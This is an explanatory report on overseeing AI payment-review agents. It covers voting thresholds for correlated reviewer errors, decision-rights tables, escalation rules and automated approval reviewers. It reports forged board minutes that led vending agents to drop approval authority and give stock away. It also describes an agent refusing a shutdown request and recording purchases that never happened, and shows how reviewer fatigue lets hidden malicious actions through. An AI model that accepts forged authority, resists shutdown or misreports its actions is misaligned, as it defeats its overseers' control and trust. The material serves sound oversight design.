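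A hierarchy can reduce the cost of reviews. If each reviewer sees only what the previous one approved, the outcome is the same as under unanimity, but the process stops at the first refusal. With the payments reviewers' error rates, this would take an average of 2.64 reviews per request instead of 3. Tokens cost so little that the 12% saving isn't worthwhile. The company would also have no verdicts from the reviewers after the first refusal, and it needs those to find out which errors the reviewers share.

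### What shared errors do to a committee

Sah and Stiglitz assume in their formulas that members err independently. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, allow members' errors to be correlated, and the correlation can differ between good and bad proposals.

In the basic version of their model, each agent gives a proposal a hidden score and approves it if the score falls below a cutoff. The score is

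score = √ρ × *W* + √(1 − ρ) × *e*,

where *W* is a factor common to all the agents, *e* is specific to one agent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ is the correlation between two agents' scores. At 0 the agents err independently, and as it approaches 1 they become copies of one another. Because ρ measures hidden scores and *r* measures actual errors, the two are different numbers, and ρ is usually the larger. For forged invoices, *W* could represent how convincing the forgery is, with low values for the most convincing ones.

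If reviewers approve 20% of bad requests and ρ = 0.6, a forgery of average quality has a 9% chance of getting any one reviewer's approval. The chance rises to 46% for a forgery one standard deviation more convincing than average, and to 87% at two standard deviations. Once *W* is fixed, the reviewers' remaining errors are independent, so adding members to a committee that decides by majority makes it more likely to refuse the average forgery but also more likely to approve one that each member has an 87% chance of approving. A large committee will almost always approve that forgery.

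No number of members removes this error. An unlimited committee that decides by majority will approve every forgery that has more than an even chance with a single member. If *p* is the probability that one agent is right, the error rate that remains is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the answer is 13.9%. An unlimited number of extra reviewers would remove less than a third of one reviewer's 20% error rate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same limit for the best possible way of combining the votes, so a cleverer method of counting would not get round it.

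Li and Hai judge a voting rule by its loss:

loss = share of good proposals refused + κ × share of bad proposals approved.

Refusing everything gives a loss of exactly 1, so any rule with a higher loss is worse than having no committee and paying nobody. Raising κ never makes the best rule more permissive, whatever the pattern of shared errors.

A strict rule such as unanimity is supposed to protect against bad proposals because several members are unlikely to miss the same problem, but shared errors weaken that protection as ρ rises on bad proposals. If members share more errors on bad proposals than on good ones, complete agreement can even be a warning sign. In one nine-member example, Li and Hai find that nine approvals are weaker evidence of a good proposal than eight approvals and one refusal.

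The model was tested on votes from 28 language models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each language model approved or rejected 1,557 items, which were factual claims with evidence, worked mathematics solutions, short programs, and answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Between 44% and 50% of the items in each group were bad. Each language model voted four times on every item, once with the randomness in its output turned off and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

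In Li and Hai's tests, repeated votes by one model were nearly identical. The median hidden correlation between them was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs reduced the loss by only 0.001. In Liu's study of credit memos, asking one agent three times and refusing after any objection saved money. That rule, Liu's best, is stricter than a majority, which accounts for some of the difference between the two results. Li and Hai also asked for one-word verdicts. When they let five models reason first in a smaller check, the correlation between runs on bad items fell to 0.80. Different models shared fewer errors than repeated runs of one model did, but still many. Pairs of open models from different families had an average hidden correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones.

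Li and Hai then used half of the items to estimate each member's approval rates and each pair's correlations, and used these estimates to choose voting thresholds for the other half. The committees had three to nine members, and κ ranged from 0.25 to 4. The losses below are averages, multiplied by 100.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, treating errors as independent | 52.50 |
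| By cost, using the measured shared errors | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement over majority voting came from taking costs into account, which requires only κ and each member's two approval rates. Modelling shared errors added little on average, although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. The correlation estimates were also rough. Most of the estimated correlation tables were mathematically impossible until adjusted, and the method can't measure a model that approves or rejects almost everything. A company should therefore start by estimating its costs and error rates accurately.

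### The threshold for the payments committee

With independent errors, requiring all three payments reviewers to approve is slightly better than requiring two. The loss is 0.271 + 2.63 × 0.008 = 0.292 with three approvals and 0.028 + 2.63 × 0.104 = 0.302 with two. A loss of 1 equals the $380,000 that the company would lose by refusing everything, so the two rules cost about $111,000 and $115,000 a month.

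Suppose the reviewers share errors on bad requests. On half of those requests they all vote the same way, approving with a probability of 20% and otherwise refusing. On the other half they vote independently as before. This gives an error correlation of 0.5, so the three reviewers are worth 1.5 effective votes on bad requests. Unanimity now lets through 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4% of them, and two-of-three lets through 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2%. The loss rises to 0.545 under unanimity and 0.428 under two-of-three. The company should therefore switch to two-of-three, since unanimity would cost it an extra $44,000 a month.

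The two rules differ only on requests that get exactly two approvals. If errors are independent, about 236 requests a month get two approvals, and 4.8 of them (2.04%) are bad. That is just above the 1.96% at which refusing becomes cheaper than paying. If the reviewers instead all vote the same way on half of the bad requests, those requests never get exactly two approvals. Only 2.4 of the 233 requests that do are then bad (1.03%), so paying is cheaper. The number of bad requests that all three approve also rises, from 0.4 a month to 5.2. Raising the threshold can't stop those, because three approvals is already the maximum.

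Even a few shared errors can change which rule costs less. The two rules cost the same if the reviewers vote as one on about 4% of bad requests. The result also depends on where the shared errors fall, as the third row of this table shows.

| Assumption | Loss if all three must approve | Loss if two approvals are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 0.292 | 0.302 |
| Reviewers vote as one on half of bad requests | 0.545 | 0.428 |
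| Reviewers vote as one on half of all requests | 0.459 | 0.464 |
| Reviewers vote as one on half of bad requests, after the fixed check | 0.435 | 0.268 |

When reviewers vote as one equally often on good and bad requests, both rules' losses move the same proportion of the way towards a single reviewer's loss of 0.626, so the order of the two rules doesn't change. This is why Li and Hai measure good and bad proposals separately. A single correlation for all requests would not distinguish the second row from the third.

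The last row allows for the fixed check, which removes 20 of the 50 bad requests before the reviewers see them. That lowers κ to (30 × $20,000) ÷ (950 × $400) = 1.58, which favours the more permissive rule. But the bad requests that get past the check may be harder to judge. If each reviewer approves a third of them instead of a fifth, the losses in the last row become 0.563 for unanimity and 0.496 for two-of-three. Two-of-three is still better, but if the reviewers' errors were independent, unanimity would have the lower loss, 0.330 against 0.437. The company should therefore measure its reviewers on the kinds of request that reach them.

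Two-of-three also has a lower loss than one reviewer alone, 0.428 compared with 0.626 before the fixed check. A better reviewer, one that approved 95% of good requests and 10% of bad ones, would have a lower loss than either on its own, at 0.05 + 2.63 × 0.10 = 0.313. Finding stronger members can therefore reduce the loss more than adjusting the voting rule.

### Measuring and choosing the members

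The evidence is mixed on whether buying models from different companies makes reviewers more independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Turkmen and colleagues found a similar gap on medical questions. In Kohli's panel, however, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family once they accounted for ability. Using different vendors is worth trying, but the company setting up the committee has to measure whether their models make different mistakes.

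Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. This isn't always true when models share errors. For that case, they propose starting with the most accurate model and then repeatedly adding whichever one contributes the most new information about the right answer, given the votes of those already chosen. For five-member committees answering medical questions, this gave an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A method that put more weight on avoiding similar answers did worse, at about 17.3%, because it added weak models early, including the eleventh most accurate of the twelve as its third choice.

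A weaker model can still be worth including if it makes up for what the others miss. Li and colleagues began with their five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth, and the replacements between fifteenth and thirty-second. The new panels made more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The gains in both studies are small, and they came from choosing models for what they added to the rest of the panel rather than for how unusual their answers were.

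The payments company can apply this directly, but it first needs a set of requests that it knows to be good or bad, such as invoices that suppliers and managers have since confirmed, and proven frauds. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 items, but only 30 bad requests a month get past the fixed check, and the company won't discover all of them, so it will probably have to add invented bad requests. Even with 200 bad requests, a measured approval rate of 20% has a margin of error of about five and a half percentage points.

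Every candidate then votes on every request without seeing the others' votes, because discussion can spread one member's mistake to the rest. The company records the votes and calculates how often each candidate approves good requests and bad ones, and how often each pair of candidates makes the same mistake on each kind of request.

With ten candidates there are 120 possible committees of three, and each can use any of three thresholds. A program can apply all 360 combinations to the recorded votes and calculate the loss of each. The recorded votes already contain the shared errors, so the company doesn't need to model them separately. But the best of 360 combinations will have done well partly by luck. The company should choose a combination using half of the requests and check the result on the other half, as Li and Hai did, with the best single reviewer included in the comparison.

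The threshold also depends on κ, which is an estimate, so the company should work out how far κ could move before another rule became cheaper. In the example where reviewers vote as one on half of the bad requests, two-of-three is the best rule for any κ between 0.14 and 5.06. With everything else unchanged, a bad payment would have to cost more than about $38,000 before unanimity became cheaper, so an error of a few thousand dollars in the $20,000 estimate would not change the best rule. If the reviewers' errors were independent, unanimity would become cheaper once κ passed 2.53. The company's κ of 2.63 is so close to that point that the choice between the two rules would hardly matter.

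Replacing one reviewer's model changes that reviewer's approval rates and the errors it shares with each of the other two. A more accurate model could therefore make the committee worse if it fails on the same requests as another reviewer. Before using the new model, the company should run it on the same labelled requests, together with recent ones, and recalculate the loss for all three thresholds. The finance director can then approve the model and the number of votes required together.

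## Deciding who may propose, overrule and carry out

A company can use a *table of decision rights* to list who may do what for each kind of action, and up to what amount. The table can answer questions left open by a rule that a payment goes ahead with two approvals out of three. If a request names a supplier's old bank account and the supplier reviewer has the new details, may it correct the request or only refuse it? If the compliance reviewer finds that a payment breaks a contract but the other two approve it, does the money go out? If it does, who may try to get it back?

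### What the table has to list

A party may propose an action, advise on it, approve it, veto it, replace it with a different one, carry it out or reverse it. Advice is not binding. A reviewer's vote counts towards approval but doesn't decide the outcome alone, whereas a veto stops the action even if everyone else approves. The right to replace an action is stronger than a veto because the replacement takes effect without anyone else proposing or approving it.

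Bain & Company's *RAPID® Decision Making*, a framework for people, divides a decision among five roles: recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. Ideally one party decides. If a group does, its members should settle beforehand what happens when they disagree. People in the "agree" role check legal and other mandatory requirements, but if they can't reconcile their views with the recommender's, the decider decides. The decider can therefore overrule the legal department, and a company that wants its compliance reviewer to be able to stop an unlawful payment needs a separate rule. RAPID also has no role for reversing a decision.

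Bristol City Council's *Finance Scheme of Delegation* (2025) lets officers approve their own spending up to £500, budget holders approve up to £25,000, heads of service up to £100,000 and directors up to £250,000. A policy committee must approve spending of £500,000 or more, and only certain senior officers may then authorise the payment. The council builds the limits for general spending into its finance system, which sets each officer's limit according to their post.

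Words such as "consult" need a definition, because an agent told to "consult the finance director" might send a message and carry on without waiting for the answer. Bristol's directors may use their highest band only "following consultation" with an executive director. A footnote defines this as discussion and written agreement, so the executive director has a veto. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Scheme of Delegation* (2024) distinguishes endorsement from approval. For projects above £3 million, an investment committee endorses the proposal before the chief executive approves it.

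It makes little sense to let agents approve their own small sums, because reviewing a request costs about a dollar in tokens and an agent can submit hundreds of small requests in an afternoon. Self-approval makes sense for people because a colleague's time can cost more than the occasional mistake. Limits should also cover totals, or a buyer could split a $120,000 invoice into three to stay under the limit. Bristol, for example, counts the year's earlier transfers between budgets towards its limit on transfers.

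Both schemes generally pass an absent officer's powers up to that officer's superior. The payments company can do the same for its employees, but an agent's rights should never pass to another agent, since that could undo the separation of duties. If the agent that makes payments stops working, payments should wait.

### Whether a reviewer may replace a proposal

A reviewer that can change proposals can introduce errors as well as correct them. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured both effects by applying two rules to the same reviews.

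Each task had seven options, a binding constraint and a goal. In the "spatial" tasks, seven imaginary parties each preferred a different policy. The goal was to choose the policy closest to everyone's preferences from those within a set distance of one protected party's preference. In the portfolio tasks, the options were sets of public projects, and the goal was to choose the set with the greatest total benefit that stayed within a budget and reached enough of a protected group. Ali planted three proposals in each of 96 tasks of each type: the correct one, one that broke the constraint, and one that met the constraint but wasn't the best. A language model then reviewed each proposal and recommended an option.

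Under the broad rule, any readable recommendation became the decision. Under the narrow rule, which Ali calls an evidence gate, the reviewer also had to fill in a record showing that the proposal broke the constraint and that the replacement did not. A program checked the record against the task data, and if the record failed, the original proposal stood. Both rules used the same review, so any difference in outcome came from the reviewer's authority, not its skill.

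On the spatial tasks, the broad rule spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals with each of the two models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The narrow rule spoiled none and turned just as many constraint-breaking proposals into the best option. However, it gave up improvements to proposals that were permissible but not the best. The broad rule turned 2 of the 96 proposals of this kind into the best option with Qwen and 6 with Mistral. On the portfolio tasks, the reviewers improved far more of these proposals, so the narrow rule gave up far more improvements.

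The table shows how much more often the narrow rule ended at the best option than the broad rule did, in percentage points.

| Tasks and model | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke the constraint | Proposal was permissible, not best | Break-even share of correct proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 2.3% |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 | 6.6% |
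| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 | 46.2% |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 | 68.3% |

The directions of the effects on correct and permissible proposals follow from the rules, since the narrow rule leaves both alone. Their sizes depend on the reviewer, and they determine which rule is better for a given mix of proposals. Leave aside proposals that break the constraint, where the two rules hardly differ, and let *c* be the share of the rest that are correct. For Qwen on portfolios, the narrow rule's average advantage is

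*c* × 59.4 − (1 − *c*) × 51.0.

This is zero when *c* = 51.0 ÷ (59.4 + 51.0) = 46.2%. If more than 46.2% of the proposals are correct, the narrow rule is better.

Ali also let the models make their own spatial proposals, which allows a rough check of this arithmetic. Of Qwen's proposals that satisfied the constraint, 8 of 82 (9.8%) were correct, above the break-even share of 2.3%, and the narrow rule did better by 6.3 points. Of Mistral's, 4 of 93 (4.3%) were correct, below the break-even share of 6.6%, and the broad rule did better by 2.1 points, although a gap that small could be chance.

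The figure of 85 out of 96 partly reflects how hard the spatial tasks were for two small models. In an easier version, which Ali intended to have only one option that satisfied the constraint, the broad rule spoiled 8 of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and 5 with Mistral. A stronger reviewer would probably spoil fewer, which would raise the break-even share and strengthen the case for broad authority.

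The reviewers might also have replaced so many correct proposals because the form always asked for a recommendation. On 48 of the spatial tasks, Ali therefore gave them a menu that let them retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen then retained all 48 correct proposals, but it also retained all 48 permissible ones that it could have improved and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews. The menu protected correct proposals only with Qwen, whereas the narrow rule protected them with both models.

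An agent that can only advise can still do damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) attached a critic model to working agents. The critic was accurate. Given one failing run and one successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step or only added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, the warnings alone cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 37%. Another, GLM-4.7, lost less than 4 points.

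Vasudev and colleagues derive a break-even rule of their own. Suppose an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks without help, and that intervention rescues a share *r* of those failures but spoils a share *d* of the successes. Intervention helps if *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, which means

*p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*).

They suggest estimating these three numbers in a pilot of about 50 tasks. In a household robotics simulation, the pilot gave *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%, so intervention would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention produced a gain of 2.8 points in the full test.

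The payments company is at the other extreme, with bad requests making up only about 3% of those that reach its reviewers. Assuming a spoiled request costs as much as a bad one, a reviewer that repairs half of the bad requests by rewriting them is worth having only if it spoils fewer than 1.6% of the good ones. A spoiled request could easily cost that much, because a reviewer that enters the wrong account sends the money to the wrong place, whereas wrongly refusing a good request costs only $400.

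Payments reviewers should be able to refuse requests but not change them, because a reviewer that rewrites a request also becomes its proposer. A reviewer that knows the right account should refuse the request and give the reason. The buyer can then submit a new request for all three to judge.

Ali's narrow rule is more useful to the company as a condition for a veto. A simple vote lets two reviewers who missed a breach of contract overrule the one that found it. An unconditional veto for every reviewer would prevent this, but it would amount to requiring unanimity. In the earlier example where reviewers vote the same way on half of the bad requests, unanimity would cost about $63,500 a month more than two-of-three after the fixed check.

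The company can solve this by letting a single reviewer stop a payment if a program confirms the reviewer's evidence. Suppose a contract caps a consultant's fees at $5,000 a month and a new invoice would bring the month's total to $6,200. Finding the relevant clause takes judgement, but a program can confirm that the words the reviewer quotes are in the contract and that the invoices exceed the cap. The company still has to decide which rules justify a veto. Ali warns that a gate built on an incomplete constraint can "preserve the wrong objective very reliably".

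### The table for the payments committee

The table has to include people as well as the agents. An accounts manager and a clerk work under the finance director, and an administrator looks after the agents' software. A different employee administers the auditor. A "checked record" is evidence, confirmed by a program, that a rule was broken.

| Action | Propose | Advise | Approve | Veto | Replace | Carry out | Reverse |
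| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a supplier, up to $50,000 | Buyer | Accounts manager | Two of three reviewers | Any reviewer with a checked record; finance director | Nobody | Payer | Finance director |
| Pay a supplier, over $50,000 | Buyer | Accounts manager | Two of three reviewers and the finance director | Any reviewer with a checked record | Nobody | Payer | Finance director |
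| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Buyer | Supplier reviewer | Accounts manager | Finance director | Nobody | Clerk | Accounts manager |
| Email a supplier about a refused invoice | Buyer | Any reviewer | One reviewer | Accounts manager | The approving reviewer | Buyer | Nobody |
| Add a precedent | Any reviewer | Auditor | Accounts manager | Finance director | Nobody | Clerk | Accounts manager |
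| Change a reviewer's model or instructions, or the voting rule | Administrator | Auditor | Finance director | Chief executive | Nobody | Administrator | Finance director |
| Stop all payments | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Nobody | Nobody | Auditor, accounts manager or finance director, alone | Finance director |
| Change this table | Finance director | Auditor | Chief executive | Board | Nobody | Administrator | Chief executive |

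The $50,000 limit follows from the voting rule. With the same shared errors and after the fixed check, two approvals are the cheapest rule until a bad payment costs about $64,000, assuming that large requests are bad as often as small ones. Rounding down leaves a margin. Requiring all three reviewers to approve requests above the limit would block 27% of good ones, so the table instead adds the finance director, who may notice things that the models miss. The limit applies to each supplier's total over 30 days, so splitting an invoice doesn't avoid it.

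The email is the only action a reviewer may rewrite. According to Ali, broad authority is easier to defend when the goal is a matter of discretion, correct proposals are rare and reviewers are good at improving the incorrect ones. An email has no single correct version, and a clumsy rewrite does little harm as long as the email can't commit the company to pay.

The voting rule has its own row because whoever controls how votes are combined can change the outcome without changing any votes. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which wrongful authorisations ranged from 0 to 6 of 12 cases depending only on the rule that merged the agents' proposals. One wrongful authorisation occurred because the merge rule counted an agent's "unknown" as a losing vote. The payments committee does not treat "cannot tell" as approval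 or rejection, so if the supplier reviewer can't confirm who owns an account, the request waits even if the other two approve.

The right to reverse a payment depends partly on the banks. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a summary of rules for ordinary US bank transfers, allows reversals only within five banking days of settlement and only for specific errors, such as duplicates, wrong recipients and wrong amounts. Even then, the receiving bank doesn't have to process the reversal. A payment made exactly as a forged invoice requested doesn't fit any of these errors neatly. Fedwire, a transfer service run by the Federal Reserve, settles payments immediately and irrevocably, so nobody can hold a right to reverse them. The payer should therefore use ordinary transfers by default. The auditor should read the log every day, because a monthly audit would catch most errors after the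 five-day window had closed.

The table has no row for urgent payments. Bristol's rules provide for emergencies such as natural disasters and court orders, but even then a senior officer needs a committee chair's agreement and must write a full report explaining the decision. Urgency is a poor reason to skip review, because three agents can review an invoice in minutes and a fraudster may invent the urgency.

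### When authority exists only in messages

Even when a company fills in such a table, the rights may mean little in practice. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Cash announced in a Slack message that "all financial decisions require CEO approval".

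Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than a hundred. Most of the requests might have deserved approval, so that rate alone doesn't prove poor judgement. The refunds are stronger evidence, because Cash tripled their number and doubled the number of store credits. Both gave up all the revenue, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive.

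Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, Cash had the right to refuse it, but both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

The chief executive's authority was also insecure. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to reinstate Cash in the role.

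Journalists at the Wall Street Journal went further in late 2025, when Anthropic let them test a similar machine in their newsroom. Joanna Stern, who stocked it, describes the result in an article that To Vima republished. One reporter gave Claudius a forged document about the company's legal status and fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's "approval authorities" and all for-profit vending. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything in the machine became free.

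Cash's authority, like the forged minutes, was text that two agents had read, so anyone who could send them a convincing document could change who was in charge. Anthropic's account mentions no software that would have blocked a sale Cash had not approved. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals and rules as its context filled up with instructions and conversation, but a fresh context would not have fixed the weakness in Cash's authority. The model also had fewer guardrails than those Anthropic offers its customers.

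Newer agents may be harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff at Fortune magazine. Vendo also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a person. Both refusals may have been right, since the employee may have had no authority to ask. But an agent that judges authority from messages has to guess each time, and the finance director's right to stop payments shouldn't depend on whether the paying agent guesses correctly. In the same test, Vendo recorded items as bought when they were not while handling a flood of requests, which is a reason not to rely on agents' own notes.

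Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes in Project Vend was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times with its research tools before it made an offer. It also thinks that Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise, succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. This evidence is modest because the project changed models, tools and instructions along the way. Limited access also constrained Claudius, which had no payment interface in the office experiment and so had to ask a person before buying anything.

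### Comparing the table with what each party can do

Gaps between written rights and real ones also occur in ordinary software. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) look for these gaps by listing outcomes, such as deleting a protected file, and finding the smallest groups of people and agents that can bring about each one by any route. They applied this method to 599 outcomes in three coding agents. OpenCode has a planning mode that restricts file editing, but the agent can still run commands that change files. A single agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes without anyone's approval in both planning and building modes.

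In Codex, the Full Access setting barely changed the number of outcomes the system could produce, which rose from 597 to 599. But the share that the assistant could bring about without anyone else's agreement rose from 53% to 100%.

Listing outcomes would have exposed the problem with Cash's refunds. A company that controls only "discounts" leaves other ways to give money away, so the payments table should cover every way money can leave the company, including customer refunds and credits if the agents can issue them.

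Chen and colleagues also distinguish between adding another holder of a right and requiring another party to take part. If the payments company adds a second payer that can make the same transfers, it gains a backup but no extra protection. Its protection comes from requiring the buyer, two reviewers and the payer to all take part in a $10,000 payment.

However, a smaller group of two is enough, because the administrator and the finance director can together rewrite the agents' instructions. If the software lets the administrator edit them alone, one person is enough, whatever the table requires. Requiring a second person to release every edit would prevent this, unlike adding a fourth reviewer.

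## Deciding when a case goes to a higher authority

The table of decision rights does not settle every case. The supplier reviewer may be unable to tell who owns an account, two company rules may conflict, or the finance director may be on holiday when a $70,000 invoice falls due. An *escalation path* is the procedure for such cases. It specifies which events send a case to a higher authority (the triggers), who receives it, what the case file must contain, how long the receiver has to answer, and what happens if nobody does.

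### When a review is worth its cost

A person's review costs money whether or not it finds anything. It is worth having when

chance that the decision is wrong × cost of the error > cost of the review.

If a review costs $60, the agent should escalate a payment with $20,000 at stake when the chance of error is above 60 ÷ 20,000 = 0.3%, and one with $600 at stake when it is above 10%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold has the lowest expected cost, provided the agent estimates its own accuracy correctly. An agent that overestimates its accuracy acts too often and one that underestimates it escalates too often, and the cost grows with the size of the bias.

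The payments company can estimate the chance of error from the reviewers' votes. The table below covers the 980 requests that pass the fixed check each month. It continues the earlier example, in which the reviewers all vote the same way on half of the bad requests. Paying a bad request costs $20,000, and refusing a good one costs $400.

| Approvals | Requests a month | Committee's decision | Chance it is wrong | Expected cost of error per request |
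| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 696 | Pay | 0.45% | $90 |
| Two | 232 | Pay | 0.62% | $124 |
| One | 31 | Refuse | 82% | $327 |
| None | 21 | Refuse | 4.6% | $18 |

Only the last row is below $60, so the rule would send 959 of the 980 requests to a person, including every payment that all three reviewers approved. Reading them would take 719 hours a month, which is more than four full-time jobs. If the readers never made a mistake, the rule would still save the company about $44,000 a month after paying for their time.

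### When review time is limited

Suppose the accounts manager is the company's only reviewer and can spare 75 hours a month, enough for 100 reviews, or five per working day. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models human reviewers as a queue in which cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The backlog grows without limit unless fewer cases arrive than the reviewers can finish, and delays become long well before arrivals reach the reviewers' capacity. If the manager finishes five cases a day on average, the average time from arrival to decision is one working day with four arrivals a day, four days with 4.75, and ten days with 4.9.

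The company should therefore plan for four cases a day, or 80 a month. If it ranks cases by expected saving, the 31 requests with one approval come first, followed by 49 of the requests with two approvals. Any further review would displace one that saves $124, so $124 replaces $60 in the rule. The company now escalates a payment with $20,000 at stake when the chance of error reaches 0.62%, and one with $600 at stake when it reaches about 21%. When cases still arrive too fast, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

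The ranking should also reflect what a reviewer can do about an error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority depends on the chance of error, the harm, the cost of review and whether review can fix the problem. For example, an accounts manager who spends 45 minutes on a case probably can't resolve it if nobody can establish who owns the supplier. In the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone did about as well as this approach on one measure and worse on another, although the second result depends on assumptions about which errors people can correct.

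### People who approve without reading

So far the person has caught every error, but the evidence from people who supervise coding agents is much less encouraging. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

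Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate could be correct. To test whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall rate is very low, even considering that the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and that Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts.

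Experienced reviewers may also read less. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers whose approval rate for agents' code rose with experience left 22% fewer comments per review. Their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog rather than more careful reading. The study recommends rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how reviewer fatigue affects an escalation policy. A guard program scored 125 coding-agent actions for risk and escalated the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews and became less reliable with each one after that. When that number was 25, the safest policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. This difference follows from the assumption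 that reviewers tire, and Turan did not fit the fatigue curve to real people.

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In the same simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated 26% of routine actions, the attack never worked until the attacker added about 100 harmless ones. A fraudster could try this on the accounts manager by sending dozens of odd but harmless invoices in the same week as a large forged one.

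The payments company's accounts manager should catch at least 48% of the bad payments among those with two approvals for reviewing them to be worthwhile, and at least 67% among those with three. A careless review of such a payment wastes $60 but does no other harm, because the committee was going to pay anyway.

Requests with one approval are riskier to send to the manager, who can release money that the committee would have kept. This is worthwhile only if the manager catches about 93% of the bad ones. A manager who caught 13.6%, as the testers did, would pay about five of the six bad requests in this group each month, leaving the company about $91,000 worse off than if it had refused them all. The company should let the committee's refusals stand, even though these requests came first in the ranking, and use the manager's time to review payments that are about to go out.

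### Second models that answer approval requests

By late 2026, several widely used coding agents could send approval requests to a second model instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the version in Codex, where the reviewer is a separate agent that sees a short transcript and the exact action, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses, the first agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the first agent's current turn. The user can override a refusal for a single retry of the exact action, which the reviewer still checks. Codex treats a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

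Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI's own use of an automatic reviewer. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval, and the reviewer allowed 713. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the other seven, so it stopped to ask a person three times instead of 720. In a test with invented cases of overeager agents, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions it should have refused. Testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it may miss a model hiding its intentions.

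Claude Code's version, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

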